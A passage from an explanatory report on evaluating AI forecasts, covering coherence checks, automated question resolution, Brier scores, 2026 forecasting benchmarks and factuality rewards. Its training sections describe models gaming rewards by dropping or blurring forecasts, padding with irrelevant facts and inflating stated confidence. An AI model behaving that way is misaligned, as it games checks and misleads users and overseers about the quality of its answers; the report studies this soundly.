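guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The formula gives zero when a and b add up to 1. It gives about 0.0001 for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only at 0.01 or more. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, almost six times as much. This makes sense because the 0.01 forecast almost rules out an event that has an 11% chance according to the 0.89 forecast.

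### Do coherent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether models that break these rules also make worse forecasts. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended, but the researchers already knew the outcomes. They used GPT-4o to combine the questions into logically related groups. They then used another model call to reject groups that lacked the intended relation, and a relevance score to filter out odd pairings, such as a question about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows.

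The researchers asked the models each question separately, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. They tested eight models on ten checks, most of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows the correlation between each model's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means less coherent models tended to make less accurate forecasts.

| Check | Requirement | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
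| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
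| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check has a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. With ten checks and at most 15 forecasters, some high figures could arise by chance. But both conditional checks did well on both sets, which is harder to attribute to chance. Several others, including negation on the news questions, gave little or no useful signal.

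Better models may simply be better at everything, including arithmetic with probabilities. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The combined coherence score's correlations with the Brier scores were only slightly higher. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a careful forecaster, had clearly higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

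Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's return on the next day, such as an unusually large fall, with each question in a separate session. They then used a program to calculate the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The average guaranteed profit per unit bet ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock prices in training, which would have improved both scores.

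Coherence also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. A model that sees every question at once can make its answers consistent without knowing anything more about the stock, so coherence is then weaker evidence of good forecasting.

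### Forcing forecasts to agree

If incoherent models make worse forecasts, making their forecasts coherent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the program writes related questions, prompts a model for a forecast on each, finds the coherent set of prices that a trader would choose, and returns the new forecast for the original question.

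The researchers applied the method to GPT-4o mini, whose original Brier score on the news questions was 0.185. When the program enforced the negation rule over four rounds, the average negation violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened to 0.201 and violations of the conditional rule more than doubled. Enforcing agreement between paraphrases improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175, and enforcing the expected evidence rule improved it to 0.173. They concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on rules it had not enforced.

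The program does not guarantee coherence even on the rule it enforces. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines 0.5 and 0.6 to answer the first question, which gives about 0.55, and combines 0.6 and 0.7 to answer the second, which gives about 0.65, so its answers to two equivalent questions still differ.

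Accuracy on a single question can fall even when making a set of forecasts coherent reduces its total error. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem to show that replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. The guarantee doesn't extend to the one question a user cares about. Suppose a model gives 0.8 for a March cut and 0.6 for no cut. ArbitrageForecaster would change the first figure to 0.62. If the bank then cuts, the two forecasts have a lower total error, but the answer to the user's question is less accurate.

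This will happen often if models forecast the reworded questions less accurately than the originals. In a later study, the forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and a worse score of 0.176 on their opposites, even though answering one question in each pair also answers the other.

### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out which of two conflicting forecasts deserves more trust. Its example is a candidate given a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%,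 it changes a first forecast that was already right. The numbers alone can't show which case applies, but the reasons behind the forecasts might, for instance if one forecast rests on recent polls and the other on general economic conditions.

Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a cluster of related questions. These include its opposite, a nested series of narrower or broader events, and sometimes a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The average cluster has about seven questions, including the original.
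2. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answers every question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. The search is limited to sources published before the question's release date.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the whole cluster, with all the probabilities and reasons, and produces a new probability for each question.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to reduce the Brier score, violations of the rules, and the distance from the original forecasts, weighting the three roughly equally. They calculated the Brier score only on the original questions, because they did not directly observe outcomes for the other questions.

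The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics. All came from the benchmark ForecastBench and were newer than the models. The researchers averaged the results for the two groups with equal weight. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. The table compares the method with simpler ones and with versions of it that lack one part. Negative figures are improvements on the original GPT-5.1 forecasts. "Sum rules" cover probabilities that must add up to 1, and "order rules" cover nested events.

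| Method | Brier score | Violations of sum rules | Violations of order rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, untrained, told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
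| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The two methods that removed every coherence violation produced less accurate forecasts than the full method. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts from the probabilities alone, without the original reasons, made the score 4.0% worse.

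Most of the gain in accuracy from Yuan and colleagues' method seems to come from training a model on past outcomes to weigh the reasons for a forecast, rather than from making the forecasts agree. In the table, removing the penalty for violations left the Brier score about the same, as did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question. Only removing the reasons clearly reduced the gain. Even the simple average of ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method, though it left far more contradictions. Yuan and colleagues argue that the method needs all its parts to improve both accuracy and coherence.

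Coherence is still useful in practice. A bank that plans its lending around one forecast and its staffing around another needs the two to be compatible. This method made forecasts much more compatible without making them less accurate.

### When coherence is evidence of accuracy

Suppose one adviser assigns a probability of 0.9 to a March cut and 0.1 to no cut, and another assigns 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs are coherent. If the bank cuts, the first adviser's squared error is 0.01 and the second's is 0.81, but comparing the probabilities within each pair could not have shown in advance which adviser would do better. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

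Contradictions do not rule out skill either. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board in ways that should not matter sometimes drastically changed its estimate of a player's winning chances, in one case by 69%. Such large errors were rare, so the program could still play extremely well.

A failed check therefore proves an error, but passing is only indirect evidence of accuracy. That evidence is weaker when a poor forecaster could easily pass. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy in the 2024 tests. A model that answers each question separately and still passes many different checks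 probably has some consistent picture of the events, though it may be wrong.

Coherence is much weaker evidence of accuracy once developers train a model to pass the checks. Yuan and colleagues found that versions of a model with and without a penalty for violations had almost the same Brier scores, but the version without the penalty broke the sum rules more than three times as badly. Someone who ranked the two by coherence would greatly overestimate how much they differ in accuracy.

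Training a model to be consistent can also do harm. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions while penalizing contradictions. Negation violations almost disappeared, but two of the four training runs produced models that did no better than chance on questions such as who is oldest in a chain of comparisons. Some of the failed models gave everything a probability of 50%, and others gave confident, consistent answers that were mostly unrelated to the truth. Adding a Brier score penalty on facts with known answers largely fixed this, and eight of ten runs met the standard set in advance. On a model with 7 billion parameters, only two of four runs met it. These results come from small models answering factual questions, and the figures may not apply to large forecasting systems. But the remedy required known answers, which for forecasts come only from past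 outcomes.

Training a model on outcomes and using coherence only as a test looks safer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of news events without rewarding coherence, and its long-term forecasts still became more consistent. Coherence that comes from better forecasting is still informative, because the model was not trained to pass the checks. Developers who do want to train on coherence could keep some types of check for testing only. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using a second model that keeps writing new checks it predicts the first will fail.

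### Who supplies the logical relations

All these tests assume that someone knows how the questions are related. A mistake about this can make the checker report an error where there is none. For example, suppose the checker is told that a March cut guarantees a rate below 4% at the end of June, when the bank could raise the rate again in May. The checker would then wrongly report an error if an adviser gave a 60% chance to a March cut and a 55% chance to a rate below 4% at the end of June.

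Andrews and Sarkar avoided the problem by building their events from fixed ranges of stock returns, so the relations followed from arithmetic. For questions in ordinary language, Yuan and colleagues used one language model to write the related questions and another to judge them. The second model rejected only one of 1,581 opposites but 35 of 404 sets of alternatives, probably because a set can easily leave out a possible outcome. The researchers then checked 150 of the approved groups by hand, 50 of each type, and found no errors. This result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% for any one type.

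Structured knowledge could help a checker find contradictions in forecasts of a central bank's March rate decision. A rule engine that contains the definition of a rate decision can derive that every meeting ends in a cut, a hold or a raise, so the probabilities of the three must add up to 1. A database of scheduled meetings can show whether the bank will have another chance to change its rate between March and June.

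However, many useful relations between forecasts are not logically necessary. An adviser who gives a 90% chance of a deep recession and a 90% chance of a rate rise does not break any law of probability. Most economists would object, but only because central banks usually cut rates in a recession, and a checker should not enforce such a pattern as a strict rule.

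## Scoring predictions once the outcome is known

Coherence tests can show that two forecasts conflict, but only the outcome shows which was closer. A checker can resolve claim (b) once the bank makes its March announcement, provided someone has defined in advance what counts as a cut.

### From "soon" to a question with an answer

If the briefing had said only that "the bank will cut soon", someone would have to turn that forecast into a question with a definite answer before scoring it.

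| Part of the question | Choice | Dispute it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | The bank announces a policy rate lower than the current one | Whether a speech hinting at a cut counts |
| Threshold | At least 0.25 percentage points lower | Whether a technical change of 0.05 points counts |
| Window | 1 January to 31 March, in the bank's time zone | Whether a cut in early April counts |
| Source | The bank's published list of decisions | Which newspaper to believe |
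| Odd cases | Emergency cuts count; a postponed meeting doesn't extend the window; if the bank abolishes its policy rate, the question is annulled | What to do when events don't fit the wording |

The finished question is only one reading of the forecast. If the writer meant "by the summer", a hold in March would not show the writer was wrong. It is therefore better to ask the forecaster, whether a person or a language model, for a probability on the finished question before the window opens.

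In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar rules for writing questions. Every question needs a start date, a deadline, and a source that will exist at the deadline. Where an event is hard to define, the rules suggest a measurable stand-in. For example, a question about war between China and Taiwan could ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That is easier to resolve, but a blockade could start a war without any missiles, so a good forecast of the stand-in may be a poor forecast of war.

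Structured knowledge is useful again at this stage. By 1 April the bank's database has a row for every meeting in the window, and a rule engine can compare the rates before and after each one. If it finds a cut of at least 0.25 points, the answer is yes; otherwise the answer is no, provided the list of decisions is complete up to 31 March. The closed-world assumption would have wrongly refuted the forecast in December, but it is now justified for those three months.

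### Writing and resolving questions by machine

Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Bosse and colleagues automated it. In their system, a language model with web access proposes up to seven rough questions from a text, such as a news article, and another step adds definitions and resolution criteria. Further model calls rate each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a program could resolve it, and the system keeps only those with top marks on all three. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after filtering and deduplication. All of them were due to resolve in the last months of 2025.

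In January 2026, three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answer to each question. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where those three disagreed. About 29% of all the questions resolved yes.

A human expert then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found that three should have been annulled and that the system had resolved four incorrectly. After adjusting for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. The system's true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them, which is just inside the margin of error for the automated questions. In a separate review, expert forecasters rejected 8.1% of a sample as ambiguous or otherwise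 flawed, so the 96% estimate may be slightly too high.

The hardest questions to resolve were about things that didn't happen and left no news. One asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they took a lack of search results as a sign that nothing had happened. This is the closed-world mistake applied to the open web, which is not guaranteed to be complete. Querying the official sanctions list would have settled the question, but the agents often failed with databases that required them to fill in a form or search box.

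Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grants on its website between October and December. Gemini checked the January version of the page and accepted its "last updated" date. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes retrieved archived copies from the right months, which is the only way to know what the page contained then. A third problem arose when a US government shutdown stopped an agency from collecting the data needed to resolve a question. Question writers can set a rule in advance for handling such cases, but the figure will still be missing.

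### Promises

A promise is a prediction about the speaker's own conduct, so a checker can resolve it much like any other prediction. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact tracks campaign promises separately from ordinary claims, with labels such as "promise kept", "compromise" and "promise broken", and others for promises in progress. This avoids calling a promise false before the politician has had time to keep it.

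Companies also make promises, often vaguer ones. In PromiseEval, a 2025 competition for language software, programs had to find promises in companies' sustainability reports and estimate when each could be verified, but not check whether the companies had kept them. The study of IPO documents described in the first section did check outcomes, and nearly 30% of its claims were classified as "indeterminate". Most of the difficulty with promises arises before the deadline, in deciding what the company committed to.

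### The Brier score

Once questions have resolved, the Brier score measures how close the probabilities were to the outcomes. For N forecasts with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and outcomes x coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is

Brier score = [(p₁ − x₁)² + … + (p_N − x_N)²] / N

Suppose an adviser gives a 70% chance to a March rate cut, 90% to inflation staying below 3%, and 40% to a new budget. The bank cuts rates, inflation stays below 3%, and there is no new budget. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, so the adviser's Brier score, which is their average, is 0.26/3, or about 0.087. The briefing's statement that the bank "will" cut, read as 100%, would score 0 if the bank cut and 1 if it did not.

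The errors are squared so that forecasters do best by giving their real opinion. Suppose an adviser believes that the chance of a cut is q and reports p. The adviser's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove in *Foresight Arena*. An adviser who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the score were the absolute difference between p and x, the adviser would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would do best by pretending to be certain.

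### Calibration, and how many forecasts it takes

If the adviser says 70% and the bank holds, the forecast may still have been right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Evaluators can instead test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Markets and other crowds are fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which collective forecasts generally matched the frequency of events but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

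Calibration alone is not enough. Someone who had answered 29% to every question in Bosse and colleagues' set would have been almost perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. A forecaster must also separate the events that will happen from those that won't, an ability they call refinement. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score ≈ uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency. Here it is 0.292 × 0.708, or about 0.207. The table gives the other parts for five models, which all forecast from web research collected in October 2025.

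| Model | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.179 |

The better models were mainly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. All five overestimated the chance of a yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. One source of error was questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within the next three months, where the answer was almost always no.

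It takes many outcomes to detect poor calibration. Suppose an adviser says 70% on ten occasions and the event happens seven times. The probability of exactly that result is 27% if the true rate is 70% and 21% if it is 60%, so the ten outcomes barely favour one over the other. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing that the true rate is 60%, the number of forecasts needed is about

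[(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 172

A bank that meets monthly would need more than 14 years to collect them, even if its adviser gave a probability of 70% before every meeting. The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent, which rate decisions in the same recession are not.

Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes even longer. If the true rate is 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Detecting that gap by the same standards would take about 660 shared forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who beats a prediction market by 0.02 would need about 350 forecasts to show it.

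Published comparisons often rest on few questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts on 16 elections. The superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting tournament records, scored 0.086, and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). Both scores included an assumed result for Alaska, where the race was still undecided. The opposite result would change the scores to 0.108 and 0.130, moving each by more than the original gap between them.

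### How well language models forecast at the end of 2026

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others from databases, for instance on economic statistics. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night. The models cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

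An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers news, breaks each question into sub-questions and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also among the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data.

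However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The company has an obvious stake in this, but the institute accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

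Tournaments on Metaculus avoid this problem because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Metaculus scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals are still hard to beat. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. In the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

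Market prices are a harder baseline to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the ForecastBench market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price and could match the market by copying it. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. A high rank on these questions may therefore be due in large part to the traders' judgment.

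Football gave a similar result. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models search the web and forecast all 104 matches. The betting market scored 0.469 and the best model 0.471. (These Brier scores add the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they are much higher than the others here.) The models' probabilities followed the odds so closely that the models were probably mostly restating them.

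Models do much worse without current information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the text of Polymarket questions. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, not far below the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of yes.

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models can forecast, but they compare different systems with different opponents.

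| Study | What the systems could use | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026 | Any tools, and prices on market questions | Superforecasters, estimated from 2024 | Best systems about equal |
| Wilson | Their makers' own tools | Professionals on the same questions | About equal |
| Dominus | Any tools, and the market price | The market price | None reliably better |
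| Ding and colleagues | Web search, including odds | Betting market | None better |
| Li and colleagues | The question alone | Overall frequency of yes | Claude models modestly better |

Question sets also differ in difficulty, so Brier scores from different sets are not comparable. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested scored 0.152 on recent ForecastBench questions, while the older GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on earlier ones, but this does not show that GPT-4.5 is the better forecaster. More research can also improve a model's score. When Bosse and colleagues supplied Gemini 3 Pro with forecasts on three to five sub-questions for each question, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, although the extra research took place two days later and may have picked up fresh news.

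On questions that resolve within months, the best specialised systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but nobody has shown that they reliably beat an active market. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised ones. Skill also varies with the subject. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) found that the best of five leading models correctly predicted the direction of a change in results 82% of the time but explained only half of the variation in the size of the change.

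### Tests on past events

A live test of a three-month forecast takes three months, so many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick, but the answer can leak to the model, as it can from a database updated since the event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature leakage when the answer comes through a web search and parametric leakage when it comes through the model's training data.

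Leakage matters most when the claimed advantage is small. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, slightly better than the median superforecaster's 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, which could account for the 0.003 lead. They also ran a live test against markets, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the markets predicted better.

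Freezing the evidence can prevent search leaks. For *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of 18.3 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit. For each past question, the database returns only posts written before a chosen date, so researchers do not need to trust the model to ignore later ones. The team also used models released before the events in question. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine small and medium-sized models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit may be smaller on ordinary questions, because the team kept only questions where earlier posts strongly supported the side that turned out to be right. For most questions, they also set the cutoff just one day before the market closed.

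Training leaks are harder to rule out, because developers often give only approximate dates for a model's training data. Li and colleagues counted a question as safely "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025. According to the dates in their paper, the training data of three of the four Claude models ran past that date, in one case to January 2026. This may not have mattered much, since the Claude models did no better on questions from before 2025, which they had more chance to memorise. A model without search may not recall the outcome of an obscure market.

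### What scoring cannot reach

Scoring works best on recurring questions that resolve soon. A forecast of unemployment in 2046 cannot be scored for twenty years, by which time the model that made it will be long out of use. A developer can show that a model forecasts well three months ahead, but short-term scores cannot confirm that it forecasts well over longer periods.

Predictions of rare events are hard to score even when the outcome is known soon. Suppose one adviser gives a 1% chance of a banking crisis each month and another gives 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still a 37% chance that 100 months will pass without a crisis. The Brier score would also barely distinguish the two advisers, because the second's expected penalty would be only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, higher per forecast. Yet the tenfold difference matters a great deal to a bank preparing for a crisis.

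A single surprising event is also weak evidence. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, in 2026. AI did solve one. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so forecasters' underestimation of AI progress year after year is stronger evidence.

Conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition comes true. When it doesn't, prediction markets refund the bets. Performance on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts still thought them worse than superforecasters in November 2026. Even a conditional forecast that comes true doesn't settle a causal claim. If unemployment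 rises after an interest-rate cut, for example, the weak economy that prompted the cut may also have caused the rise.

Finally, a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which Xu and colleagues list as an open problem. Suppose lenders trust a widely read model, and its confident forecast of a March cut leads them to lower their own rates early, giving the central bank less reason to act. Suppose also that the true chance of a cut is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the published probability. A forecast of 90% then lowers the true chance to 45% and looks badly overconfident. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 60%, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

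In this situation, forecasters no longer get the best expected Brier score by publishing the exact probability they believe. A forecaster who publishes 60% expects a score of 0.240. One who publishes 57.5% raises the true chance to 61.25% and expects 0.239, because the outcome has become slightly easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, but it grows with the forecaster's influence over the outcome. A government minister who forecasts a tax rise and then votes for it can get a perfect score without any skill at prediction.

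## Using a checker's verdicts to train or restrict a model

Developers can use a checker's verdicts and scores as a reward in training or as a filter on finished answers. In training, a program samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model to produce answers like the high-scoring ones more often. A filter passes, blocks or flags each answer without changing the model. Both uses depend on how the checker treats claims it can't settle, which may be the ones readers care about most in a briefing on interest rates.

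### What a reward teaches about forecasts

Suppose developers train a model to write central bank briefings. The table compares three ways to score what it writes about March. In the first two scoring columns, each supported claim earns a point and each unsupported claim loses one. In the last column, a whole sentence earns or loses one point, depending on the verdict for most of its parts.

| What the briefing says | Forecasts dropped | Forecasts count as unsupported | Majority verdict on the sentence |
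| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about March | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The bank will cut in March", after careful research | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "The bank will cut in March", as a guess | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "The bank may become more supportive", which the checker discards as too vague | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Inflation has fallen and unemployment is rising" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Inflation has fallen and unemployment is rising, so the bank will cut in March" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

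These figures are calculated from the scoring rules, not measured in an experiment. If the checker drops forecasts, a bad forecast doesn't lower the score. If it counts them as unsupported, the model scores higher by leaving the forecast out or making it too vague to check. Under the majority rule, adding two true facts to a forecast raises the score from −1 to 1. The researched forecast and the guess get the same score under every rule.

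Published rewards could have similar effects. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained their main model with the reward

F / (T + 1) + 0.1 × R

where T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from an answer and F is the number it finds supported. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Consider an answer with six true facts and four forecasts. If VeriScore extracts the forecasts and finds no support for them, the first term is 6/11, or 0.55. Deleting the forecasts raises it to 6/7, or 0.86. The model would gain from deleting them even if that cost it the 0.1 for the better answer.

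*Think Through Uncertainty* penalizes unsupported claims with a reward that adds 0.4 for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for each incorrect one. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of passing the check. Four forecasts that the checker marks as incorrect would cancel the 2.4 points earned by six true facts. A forecast of a March cut has almost no chance of passing in December, however likely the cut is. An answer whose claims score too low on verifiability gets −1 whatever else it contains.

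### What experiments on factuality training found

Chen and colleagues tested several ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was better than the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
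| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Imitating the most accurate of ten sample answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training a model to imitate accurate answers reduced the number of supported claims by about a quarter, which fits the worry that a model will avoid errors by leaving things out. Rewarding accuracy alone led the model to give more supported facts, but GPT-4o judged its answers worse because some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model correctly identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, then added many true statements about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this padding worse, and rewarding relevance largely fixed it.

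The evidence is limited because language models did all the judging, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results. Other developers also add safeguards against poor answers. For example, the method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards readable, high-quality answers and penalizes excessive length.

A reward can also distort a model's stated confidence. When *Think Through Uncertainty* rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together, about 95% of the model's confidence scores rose above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, the model could easily score well by stating high confidence in everything. The paper fixed this by training confidence first, using pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence, and then training correctness without changing the confidence scores. Accuracy on FactBench reached 84.4%,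 compared with 77.1% for Chen and colleagues' method.

Neither study reported what happened to forecasts, so the effects in the reward table remain deductions.

### Training on resolved outcomes

A reward based on outcomes can distinguish good forecasts from guesses. Developers usually avoid the wait by using questions from the past:

1. They choose a question whose answer became known after the model's training data ended, such as whether the bank cut its rate last March.
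2. They give the model news from before a chosen date and ask for a probability.
3. They reward it with the Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.09 if the bank cut and −0.49 if it did not. Over many questions, a model that uses the news well scores higher than one that guesses.

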